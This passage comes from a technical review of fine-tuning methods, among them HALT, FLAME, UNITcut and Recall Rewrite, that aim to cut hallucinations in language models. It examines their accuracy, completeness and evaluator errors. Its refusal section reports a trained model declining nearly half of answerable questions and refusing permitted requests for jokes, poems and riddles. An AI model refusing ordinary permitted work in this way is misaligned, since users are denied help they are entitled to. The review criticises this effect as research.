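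These examples have probably been tidied up, since the shorter targets repeat the wording of the longer ones exactly and the complete solution matches the reference word for word, which independent samples would rarely do. Still, the target for Daniel at α = 0.4 is odd. It should be the most cautious, yet it gives an exact date of death and omits the much easier fact that he was a Christian saint.

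This can happen because α selects a whole draft, regardless of how often the model makes each claim. The target can therefore include a lucky guess from the selected draft and omit a claim that appears in all the others. Five invented drafts of Edla Korvin's biography illustrate this.

| Position | True claims, which form the target | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Botanist | Born in Riga, studied in Berlin, died in 1949 | 1/4 |
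| 2 | Botanist, Turku | Born in 1880, died in 1949 | 2/4 |
| 3 | Botanist, Turku, Uppsala | Born in 1868, died in 1952 | 3/5 |
| 4 | Botanist, Turku, moss catalogue | Died in 1952 | 3/4 |
| 5 | Botanist, Turku | None | 2/2 |

The most accurate draft produces a shorter target than either of the two before it because it makes so few claims. Raising α to 1 would therefore make this target more cautious, the opposite of the setting's purpose. Sorting drafts by the number of true claims would fix this. Franzmeyer and colleagues at one point describe the worst draft as the one with the fewest correct fragments, but their rule sorts by the share of fragments that are correct.

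A developer could also keep only the claims that appear in several drafts. This would remove most lucky guesses, but it would also remove Uppsala, which the model mentions in only one draft but gives reliably when asked. To keep such facts, the developer would have to ask the model about each claim separately, which takes far more compute than generating five drafts.

### Results on four models

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on each subject, making five passes through the data. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices without changing the original weights. For comparison, they trained the same models with ordinary SFT on the reference answers, with Cheng and colleagues' Idk method, and, for biographies, with FactTune, which trains on ranked pairs of responses.

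They also tried random trimming, which cuts fragments off the end of a response without checking whether they are true. It draws the number of fragments to cut from a Poisson distribution, chosen so that the average response length matches HALT's. If HALT's gains came only from shorter answers, random trimming should do about as well.

The table compares F1 scores for HALT and ordinary SFT on two of the models. Completeness can be measured against a full answer (n_all) or against the number of correct fragments in the base model's own few-shot response (n_capable).

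| Model | Subject | SFT, n_all | HALT, n_all | SFT, n_capable | HALT, n_capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Biographies | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-70B | Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-70B | Medicine | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-70B | Code | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Biographies | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
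| Gemma-2-9B | Medicine | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Code | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The ICLR 2026 abstract of *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* claims a 4 per cent improvement in F1 over the relevant baselines. The n_all scores are much more mixed when HALT is compared only with ordinary SFT. For the two Llama models and Gemma, HALT scored higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. For Mistral-7B, it scored lower on biographies, mathematics and medicine. Some of these differences are tiny, and a few are very uncertain. Gemma's 0.41 in mathematics, for instance, has a margin of ±0.27.

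HALT scores far better under n_capable, but this measure favours it, because HALT trains the model to reproduce the same true parts of few-shot drafts that n_capable counts as the full answer. Even n_all depends partly on the base model. In mathematics and medicine, Franzmeyer and colleagues set it from the typical length of that model's own answers, so n_all is lower for a model that writes short solutions.

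The clearest loss is on biographies with Gemma-2-9B, where F1 fell from 0.15 to 0.09. Even with perfect correctness, an F1 of 0.09 would mean a completeness of less than 5 per cent. The base model wrote 9.6 claims per biography and got 6.4 per cent of them right, or about 0.6 true claims per biography. If those were spread at random, about half of its drafts would contain no true claim. With Mistral-7B, which was just as weak on biographies, HALT scored 0.13, ordinary SFT 0.14 and FactTune 0.20. HALT can only keep what is in the drafts, so it helps little when the model can produce almost no true claims about the subject.

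Giving partial answers clearly worked better than refusing whole questions. Under n_all, the Idk method, which refuses whole questions, scored 0.02 on code with Gemma-2-9B, while HALT, which gives partial answers, scored 0.44. On mathematics with Mistral-7B, Idk scored 0.09 and HALT scored 0.28. These models rarely write a program or solution that is entirely correct, so a model that must answer completely or not at all will mostly decline.

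HALT also outperforms random trimming where the model makes many mistakes. With Llama-3-8B, random trimming scored 0.05 on biographies and 0.08 on mathematics, while HALT scored 0.28 and 0.35. HALT therefore makes its cuts in better places, and answers stay long for prompts the model can handle. In medicine, Llama-3-70B scored about the same with random trimming (0.82) as with HALT (0.81), because the model made few medical errors for HALT to remove.

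### Fewer errors, half the content

For the best-known result, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a single Llama-3-70B model on equal shares of all four subjects, with α = 0.4. Its average correctness was 87 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the same base model trained on the reference answers. With few-shot prompts and no fine-tuning, the base model averaged 56.9 per cent, so ordinary SFT seems to have made it slightly less accurate.

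The paper gives three different figures for how much this reduced completeness. The results section puts the model's completeness at 25 per cent. The abstract says the model kept 53 per cent of the completeness of standard fine-tuning, and the introduction mentions "51% completeness of responses". The first two are compatible if standard fine-tuning reached 47 per cent (0.25 / 0.53). The 51 per cent is probably another estimate of the same ratio, with the comparison left out by mistake, since as an absolute figure it would be twice the completeness in the results section.

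Suppose, then, that full answers to some set of prompts would contain 100 fragments. These averages imply roughly the following.

| Training | Fragments given | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 92 | 47 | 45 |
| HALT | 29 | 25 | 4 |

HALT loses 22 correct fragments and avoids 41 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim is at least about half as bad as a missing true one. That is surely the case for most factual questions, but the tradeoff is less convincing for a mathematics problem, where the missing fragments may include the answer.

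However, F1 calculated from the same averages falls from 0.49 with ordinary SFT to 0.39 with HALT, because the harmonic mean heavily penalises low completeness. The arithmetic mean of correctness and completeness rises from 0.49 to 0.56. Franzmeyer and colleagues define F1 as the harmonic mean but elsewhere in the paper call it the arithmetic mean, and for this model, which training looks better depends on the definition.

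Franzmeyer and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare answers from a HALT-trained Llama-3-70B, this time with α = 0.6, with answers from the base model. HALT won 50.8 per cent of the time over 578 prompts. It won 66.0 per cent on biographies but only 41.8 to 45.4 per cent on the other subjects, where they suggest GPT-5 may have penalised it for leaving answers unfinished. Their conclusion that HALT does not harm general instruction-following is too broad, since every prompt came from the four subjects in the training data. Matching a base model is also a low standard for an assistant, so a comparison with the ordinary SFT model would have been more useful.

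### The cost of learning from drafts

A developer who uses HALT does not train on the reference answers, which are often better than anything the base model would write. To measure the resulting loss in quality, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained each model on the best of five drafts, errors included, and compared the result with training on the references. The table gives the average correctness of the trained models' answers.

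| Model | Mathematics: references → drafts | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 → 0.33 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.26 |

Averaged over the three subjects, each model lost between 1.7 and 3.7 points. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this marginal and take it as support for the premise that fine-tuning doesn't teach a model new knowledge or capabilities. The medicine results fit that reading well, but the mathematics results fit it less well because all four models lost 5 or 6 points, about a sixth of the score for each of the three smaller models.

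The reference solutions may have taught the models something about solving problems, or the errors in the drafts may have made the models trained on them worse. A test could use only the problems that the best draft solved completely, training one model on those drafts and another on the matching references. If the references still produced a better model, HALT would be removing useful teaching along with the errors.

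The method also takes extra computation during development. The developer has to generate five drafts for every prompt, check them all with a large evaluator, and start again for each new base model. But the trained model needs no extra sampling or checking when it answers users. Each value of α requires its own training run, so one HALT model can't be cautious for a doctor and less cautious for a student. Cheng and colleagues solved this problem for short answers by stating the desired level of caution in the prompt, and the same approach might work here.

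### How much the prompt contributes

The example prompts in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* include an instruction to list only facts "that you are certain about", and to write "Unsure from here" and stop if the model doesn't know how to go on. The triangle problem comes with the same instruction, including a phrase about facts "about the person". This instruction might well make a model more careful, whatever its training. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 7B, an instruction alone brought the truthful rate within eight points of the rate after training.

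The instruction in the examples can't explain all of the results. It is identical for all three values of α, yet changing α altered correctness by 17 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 12 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Those differences must come from the targets. The rise from 51 to 87 per cent is harder to interpret because it compares HALT with ordinary SFT, and no reported comparison separates the effect of the instruction from that of the training.

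Two tests would distinguish between them. The developer could give the ordinary SFT model the same instruction and see how far its correctness rises, though training on complete answers may have taught it to ignore such requests. The developer could also ask the HALT model the questions without the instruction. This is closer to real use, since few people who ask about Daniel the Stylite will add that they want only the facts the model is certain about.

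## Removing unknown claims from reference answers

HALT builds each target from the model's own drafts, so it loses any fact the drafts leave out. A developer can instead start from the reference answer and delete only the claims the model can't recall. Becker and colleagues developed one such method, Recall Rewrite, and compared it with three others on the same model and prompts. Recall Rewrite produced the most accurate answers of the four, but the trained model refused about half of the requests for a biography.

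### One procedure, four methods

Becker and colleagues call a training example knowledge-aligned if the base model knows every claim in the target. They describe all four methods as versions of one procedure, which handles each prompt as follows:

1. Decide whether to process the prompt at all. If not, keep the reference answer as the target.
2. Choose a starting response, either the reference answer or a draft by the base model.
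3. Split it into claims and drop the ones that count as unknown.
4. Have a second language model, the rewriter, turn what remains into fluent text, or write a refusal if too little is left.

| Method | Prompts it processes | Starting response | Claims it drops | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Those that need factual knowledge | Base model's draft | None | None |
| Evidence Rewrite | Those that need factual knowledge | Base model's draft, lengthened | Those that Wikipedia passages don't support | GPT-4o-mini |
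| UNITcut | All | Reference answer | Those that look uncertain from the model's token probabilities | GPT-4o in the original paper |
| Recall Rewrite | All | Reference answer | Those that the model can't consistently recall when questioned | GPT-5-mini |

### Training on the model's own answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) grew out of a small experiment in which fine-tuning on more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model. When Llama-2 7B wrote biographies unaided, 39.1 per cent of its claims were true, and letting it consult retrieved documents raised this to 55.4 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies and tested both without documents. The copy trained on the unaided biographies got 37.9 per cent of its claims right, compared with 35.7 per cent for the copy trained on the document-assisted ones.

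The effect was larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. Accuracy fell to 23.5 per cent when the better response came from the model with documents and the worse one from the model without them, but rose to 41.6 per cent when the model wrote both without documents and a fact-checker ranked them.

Lin and colleagues then applied the idea to general instructions, using Llama-2 70B and 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. A classifier decides whether each prompt needs facts. If it does, as with a request for a brief history of coffee, the base model writes ten answers to use as training targets, guided by five similar prompts with their human answers. Other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers.

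SFT on FLAME's targets raised biography accuracy to 49.5 per cent, from 44.7 with ordinary SFT. The average biography had 1.2 fewer true claims and 7.3 fewer false ones. But on FAVA, a set of other knowledge-heavy prompts, accuracy was 54.2 per cent with FLAME's targets and 54.4 without them. FLAME also has a second stage that uses DPO, with some pairs ranked by accuracy. With both stages, biography accuracy was 47.9 per cent, compared with 42.3 for ordinary SFT followed by ordinary DPO. Becker and colleagues tested only the first stage.

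FLAME treats everything the base model writes as knowledge, including its mistakes. Evidence Rewrite tries to fix this. The base model writes a draft, then a version twice as long so that enough is left after filtering. GPT-4o-mini splits the long version into claims, checks each against five Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the supported ones. This is close to HALT, except that the evidence comes from Wikipedia instead of the reference answer and the result is ordinary prose. Evidence Rewrite also drops true claims that the retrieved passages don't mention.

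### Finding unfamiliar claims from token probabilities

In UNITcut, by contrast, the developer keeps the reference answer and looks for claims that seem unfamiliar to the model. The obvious signal is the probability that the model gives to the words of the claim, but a word can be improbable for harmless reasons. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish uncertainty about which claim to make next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself. Their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate uncertainty about the fact:

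CCP(word) = P(alternatives with the same meaning) / P(alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

To sort the alternatives, the method uses a small model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. Suppose a reference answer says that Edla Korvin died in 1940. After "Korvin died in", the base model gives "1940" a probability of 10 per cent, "1952" 40 per cent and "Turku" 50 per cent. Turku is a place of death and doesn't contradict the year, so the calculation excludes it. The CCP is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.2. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of the CCPs of its words, with words like "the" and "in" counting as 1. If "Korvin" and "died" also have a CCP of 1, the uncertainty is 0.8.

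Fadeeva and colleagues designed this measure to flag doubtful claims in a model's own output. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reference answers, where it is less reliable. The model scores each word after reading the reference text before it, and that text may contain the answer. If an earlier sentence mentions 1940, for example, the model can copy the year without knowing it.

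The threshold is also relative. The method removes the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset, so it would remove as many for a model that had learned every fact as for one that had learned none. Wu and colleagues also limit the method to information-seeking prompts, because CCP can be unreliable for reasoning. If a solution wrongly starts with a = 3, the next step, b = a + 1 = 4, looks certain even though b is wrong too. Only 171 of the 1,022 *LIMA* examples they used were purely information-seeking.

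Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on mixtures of *LIMA* and LFRQA, a set of 14,016 long answers from seven fields. Removing the uncertain claims raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons. With all of LFRQA, accuracy on biographies rose from 50.2 to 70.5 per cent for the Llama model and from 49.6 to 54.4 per cent for the Qwen model. They also had GPT-4o judge how informative the answers were, ignoring whether they were true. The Llama model's answers became less informative in all 16 comparisons, but the larger Qwen model's did so in only five.

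A second version, UNITref, keeps the reference answer and adds a list of its uncertain claims to teach the model to flag its own doubts. The flags picked out false claims only slightly better than chance. Even at the best threshold, CCP's balanced accuracy in separating true from false claims rarely exceeded 65 per cent, where guessing gives 50. UNITcut therefore seems to work with quite a rough signal.

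### Questioning the model about each claim

Recall Rewrite replaces this signal with direct questions. GPT-5-mini first lists every claim a student would have to know to reproduce the reference answer, including claims the answer doesn't state, such as the number of lines in a haiku. Claims that depend only on context, opinion or general reasoning always stay. For each remaining claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions that should not give the answer away, and the base model answers each question twice at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-5-mini then labels each answer as stating the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither.

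The claim counts as known if both of these conditions hold:

- at least two of the five questions get at least one answer that states the claim
- at most two of the five questions get at least one answer that contradicts it

Becker and colleagues abbreviate this test as 2/1/2/1. In one of their examples, the reference answer says dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, said 27 per cent in all ten answers. That is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the model probably confused two real statistics. None of the five questions got an answer that stated the claim, and all of them got answers that contradicted it, so the claim failed both conditions. The rewriter deleted the sentence and kept the one before it, which describes dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic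 field. The deleted claim was true, but the model would have had to learn it from a single example.

How strict the test is depends on what the model says when it doesn't state the claim. If every other answer contradicts the claim, at least three questions must get two correct answers each. If the other answers are vague, one correct answer to each of two questions is enough. The table shows the chance of passing in each case, assuming the ten answers are independent.

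| Share of answers that state the claim | Chance of passing if the rest contradict it | Chance of passing if the rest are vague |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 24% |
| 30% | 0.6% | 82% |
| 50% | 10% | 98% |
| 70% | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Of the 39,853 claims that Qwen 3 4B had to recall, 79.4 per cent passed the default test. Only 53.6 per cent passed a stricter version, which requires both answers to state the claim on at least three questions. About a quarter of the claims therefore passed the default test with the help of vague answers that neither state nor contradict them.

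The test also removes facts that a model has encoded but can't recall, which Calderon and colleagues studied. Removing them is right for a model that will answer directly, since it won't reliably produce them, but the test probably removes too much for a model that will reason first.

Most reference answers changed little. The median rewritten answer kept 97 per cent of the original characters. Removing unknown claims turned 302 answers into refusals, and 1,127 of the other 3,165 lost no claims. One answer that became a refusal had correctly traced some lyrics to the Beatles song "Dear Prudence", but the model attributed them to U2 every time, so removing that claim left nothing useful.

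GPT-5-mini cost $43.98 for all 3,468 prompts, or about a tenth of a cent per tested claim. Writing the questions accounted for $27.64 of that. The total excludes the cost of running the base model to generate nearly 400,000 answers. At the same rate, a million similar examples would cost about $13,000 in fees, which a large developer could easily afford, though Becker and colleagues think that large datasets will need a cheaper test.

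### More accurate biographies, and fewer of them

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on OpenAssistant prompts with each kind of target. They then asked each model to write biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages and to describe 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark in which about half the entities have no Wikipedia page. A fact-checking system split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia or Google results. FActScore is the share of claims in an answer that are supported, averaged over all answers.

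| Training targets | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share of claims supported | FActScore | Share supported on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 | 73.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 | 80.1% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 | 81.2% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 | 84.2% |

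Recall Rewrite more than doubled FActScore on biographies, though part of that increase comes from refusals, which FActScore counts as fully supported. The share of claims supported, which excludes refusals, rose by 20 points. FLAME brought no gain on either benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more mistakes in its drafts than the 70-billion-parameter model Lin and colleagues used, and FLAME trains on all of those mistakes.

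UNITcut looks better here than expected, given its rough signal. Judging from the totals, the model trained on reference answers made about 9,000 false claims in its biographies, the UNITcut model 6,100 and the Recall Rewrite model 2,000. Compared with training on reference answers, UNITcut avoided nearly 3,000 false claims and lost only 18 true ones. Switching from UNITcut to Recall Rewrite avoids another 4,100 false claims but loses 2,500 true ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a missing true one.

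The Recall Rewrite model refused 252 biography requests, and most of these refusals were appropriate. The ordinary SFT model answered 248 of the same requests, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40 per cent of the claims were true. It described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. When both models wrote a biography, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false.

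On WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model refused 55 requests. One was about the blood thinner Lovenox, on which the ordinary model made 21 claims, all correct. The Recall Rewrite model was sometimes right where the ordinary model was wrong. For example, it correctly described Monocle3 as software for analysing RNA data from single cells, while the ordinary model called it a brain implant. But it still made false claims, including 15 about the Pokémon Glaceon, compared with four from the ordinary model.

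In a separate set of runs, Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of the refusals in the training data. With the same 2/1/2/1 test, the model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of its claims that were supported fell from 56.2 to 43.9 per cent. UNITcut did slightly better, at 45.1 per cent, and made 5,043 supported claims to this model's 2,989. Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore seems to depend more on its refusal targets than on the claims it deletes from the other answers.

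Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write 243 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many. Its training used far more data and several further stages. To study those stages, Becker and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a checkpoint after each one. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

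| OLMo 3 7B version | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share of claims supported | Share supported on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Official, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Official, after RL | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| Reference answers from OpenAssistant | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

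Training on a few thousand rewritten answers gave better results on WildHalu than the whole official process, but on biographies the final official checkpoint was more accurate and gave more true claims. Nobody has yet tested whether the gains add up when the later stages follow Recall Rewrite.

### Changing only the share of known claims

The four methods differ in many ways besides the claims they remove, so comparing them can't show that unknown claims cause the harm. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in each training set. The sets differed only in which claims that need knowledge were kept in the answers. One set kept only known claims, one kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and one kept only unknown claims. The first three results columns are for biographies.

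| Known share of claims | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Share supported on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Almost all the benefit comes from raising the share of known claims in the training set from 50 to 100 per cent, so a developer who filters too loosely may gain very little.

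The refusal counts are more surprising. All three sets contained 302 refusals, yet the models refused to write 214, 13 and 4 biographies. Kang and colleagues' argument about blind guesses may explain the difference. If some unfamiliar prompts in the training data are paired with refusals and others with facts the model doesn't know, unfamiliarity is a poor cue for refusing. Once the unknown facts are removed, unfamiliar prompts are paired mainly with refusals, so the model can learn to refuse them.

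This is the best evidence in the study that unknown claims in ordinary instruction data do harm, but it covers one model and one dataset. The answers also got shorter as the known share fell, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6. Deleting every known fact from an answer may also leave strange text, which could itself do some damage.

### Learning to refuse, and refusing too much

Refusing to write biographies of obscure people is useful only if the model can tell which questions it should decline. Becker and colleagues tested this with UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with three kinds of unanswerable ones. FalseQA has questions with false premises, NEC asks about invented concepts, and RefuNQ replaces nouns in real questions with invented ones. The rates in the table follow from the precision and recall they report for refusals, since half the questions in each set are answerable.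 As before, d′ measures how well the model separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Questions | Training targets | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Reference answers | 57% | 12% | 1.4 |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% | 1.1 |
| NEC | Reference answers | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% | 1.0 |
| RefuNQ | Reference answers | 51% | 24% | 0.7 |
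| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% | 0.9 |

Becker and colleagues point out that Recall Rewrite has the best F1 on all three sets. But F1 here rises when a model declines more unanswerable questions, and the Recall Rewrite model does that largely by declining more questions overall. Its ability to tell answerable from unanswerable questions improved on RefuNQ, stayed the same on NEC and got worse on FalseQA. It also declined nearly half of the answerable questions in RefuNQ.

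The Recall Rewrite model also refused some prompts that need no facts. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as including a placeholder in square brackets. The model opened with a refusal on 30 of them, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and raps. It satisfied the instructions on 13.3 per cent of those 30, compared with 66.7 per cent for the ordinary SFT model. On the prompts where its answer contained no refusal, the two models did about equally well, at 56.3 and 56.5 per cent. The refusals probably came from the training data, in which the rewriter had refused requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!".

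Other abilities changed less. Recall Rewrite scored slightly higher on a coding benchmark and 2.3 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None of its mathematics answers contained a refusal, and Becker and colleagues attribute the drop to random variation between training runs. This is plausible, since FLAME and UNITcut lost about as much. But 102 problems went from right to wrong and only 71 went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a gap this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time. Repeating the training runs would settle whether the drop is random.

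### Where the rewriting goes wrong

Some of these refusals come from mistakes in the data, which Becker and colleagues document in unusual detail. Their examples show that the wording of the questions matters a lot.

| Claim in the reference answer | Answers that state it | Contradict it | Do neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter is about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe | 0 | 10 | 0 | Removed |
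| Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Removed |
| The capital of the Commonwealth moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Kept |
| A large language model is trained to process and generate human language | 2 | 0 | 8 | Removed |

The two claims about Warsaw contain nearly the same information, and the model stated the removed one more often. The removed claim added the year, which the model got right nine times out of ten. But all five questions for that claim asked for both the city and the year, and on three of them one answer named the wrong city. The questions for the other claim mentioned Kraków as the old capital, which made the new capital easier to name. In total, 392 of the 8,199 removed claims (4.8 per cent) had support from at least six answers out of ten.

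A larger group, 1,575 claims or 19.2 per cent, failed without any contradictions. The claim about large language models is one of these. Most of the answers described "a language model" without the word "large", and GPT-5-mini didn't accept that as stating the claim. The two answers it did accept must have been to the same question, because the claim would have passed with one accepted answer on each of two questions.

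The rewriter then made further mistakes. It had instructions to edit as little as possible, but when it removed the general claim about language models, it also deleted a sentence about what ChatGPT can do, every part of which had passed the test. In an answer about the song "What Is Love", it removed the title and the singer but kept the question "Would you like to know more about the song?". In a programming answer, it rewrote working code to avoid a language feature because one claim about that feature was unknown.

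The worst problem was unnecessary refusals. In seven of the 302 refusals, the test hadn't removed any claims. One of these replaced the answer to a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today can have eaten pizza. In 114 cases, the test had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge, and 64 of these were answers with code. For example, a program for generating Tribonacci numbers was replaced with a refusal because the model was inconsistent about whether the numbering can start at zero or below.

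Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when no claims have been removed, but that would save only seven answers. A developer could forbid it whenever at least three-quarters of the claims remain, which would cover all 114. Some of those might deserve a refusal, because a single removed claim can be the whole answer to a question. For code, skipping the claim test and running the program would probably be better.

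### Reference answers or the model's own drafts

The dark matter example also shows why the starting text matters. FLAME would probably teach the model to repeat 27 per cent, since the model's drafts are likely to contain that figure. Evidence Rewrite would remove it if the Wikipedia passages contradicted it. Recall Rewrite starts from the reference answer, so the false figure never enters the target, and the model's false belief only causes the true figure to be deleted. However, an error in the reference will remain if the volunteer who wrote it and the model share a popular misconception, because the claim then passes the test.

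A base model's draft may omit facts that the model knows, be badly organised, or miss the point of the request. Lin and colleagues found that their model followed instructions slightly less well when trained only on its own drafts, which is partly why they kept human answers for prompts that don't need facts.

The model has already produced every claim in a draft at least once, so the developer only needs to check whether the claims are true, which is easier than finding out what the model knows. A draft can also contain true claims that the reference author left out.

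In the Qwen 3 4B results, both methods that start from reference answers have a higher share of supported claims than both methods that start from drafts. This evidence for starting from reference answers is limited because the methods also use different tests and rewriters, and the comparison omits HALT. A fairer experiment would also apply the recall test to drafts and use the same rewriter and number of refusals, so that only the starting text differed.

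## Keeping the model's own errors out of its training data

Building training targets from a model's own drafts can train the model on its own mistakes. FLAME does not filter the drafts, and it brought no gain on Qwen 3 4B. HALT and Evidence Rewrite check the drafts first, but every check misses some errors. Many methods for mathematics check only the final answer, and a few keep wrong text on purpose.

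### Errors that the evaluator misses

To check the accuracy of HALT's evaluator, Franzmeyer and colleagues hand-labelled 300 of Llama-3-70B's responses in each subject. On average, the evaluator mislabelled 0.27 of the 9.58 claims in a biography, or 2.8 per cent. In code, it misplaced the first mistake by an average of 1.14 lines, and the average program was 7.85 lines long.

Even a 2.8 per cent error rate can leave many false claims in the targets if most of the draft was false to begin with. Let p be the share of claims in the drafts that are true, and e the chance that the evaluator mislabels a claim. If e is the same for true and false claims, then

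false share of kept claims = (1 − p)e / [(1 − p)e + p(1 − e)]

Llama-3-70B gets 30.9 per cent of its biographical claims right. Out of 1,000 claims, the evaluator would keep 300 of the 309 true ones and 19 of the 691 false ones, so about 6 per cent of the claims kept for training would be false. Gemma-2-9B gets only 6.4 per cent right. Out of 1,000 of its claims, the evaluator would keep 62 true ones and 26 false ones, so about 30 per cent of the kept claims would be false.

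These figures are illustrative, because Franzmeyer and colleagues don't report how the evaluator's mistakes divide between true and false claims. The kept data would contain no errors if all the mistakes were rejections of true claims, but if they were all false claims let through, the false share would be 8 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 31 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. The evaluator's error rate also comes from Llama-3-70B's drafts, and Gemma's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

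The same reasoning applies to code. Llama-3-70B's programs have about 4.6 correct lines on average. If the evaluator is as likely to place the first mistake too late as too early, and by the same amount, the average target contains 0.57 wrong lines, or about 12 per cent of its length.

A second evaluator can catch some of these errors if the developer keeps only the claims that both evaluators pass. This helps less if the two make the same mistakes. The table applies the formula to biographies, assuming each evaluator has an error rate of 2.8 per cent.

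| Model that wrote the drafts | True claims in drafts | False share, one evaluator | Two evaluators that share half their mistakes | Two evaluators whose mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 30.9% | 6% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.9% | 16% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% | 30% | 18% | 1.2% |

The second check discards at most another 3 per cent of the true claims, so it is clearly worthwhile for weak models. The developer should choose an evaluator from a different model family, or give it a different source of evidence, so that the two make fewer of the same mistakes.

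Another option is to drop prompts whose drafts are mostly false. At this error rate, about 36 per cent of the draft claims must be true to keep the false share below 5 per cent, and none of the four models reaches that on biographies. Franzmeyer and colleagues don't report training runs with a better or worse evaluator, so it is unclear how much harm the leftover errors do.

### False beliefs that pass agreement tests

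If there are no reference answers, a developer may train the model on answers that its samples agree on. The samples can agree on a wrong answer, and how often they do depends heavily on the subject. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) took eight samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B and chose the most common answer. It was right 89.6 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems, but only 34.3 per cent of the time on graduate-level science questions.

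Training on majority answers also reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. If 60 per cent of its samples give the right answer, training raises that share, but if only 40 per cent are right and the other 60 give the same wrong answer, training makes the right answer rarer. Jang and colleagues tested a method that trains the model to prefer answers with more votes, and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.2 to 85.7 per cent in mathematics and from 32.4 to 33.7 per cent in science. These averages don't show how many questions the model now gets wrong more consistently than before.

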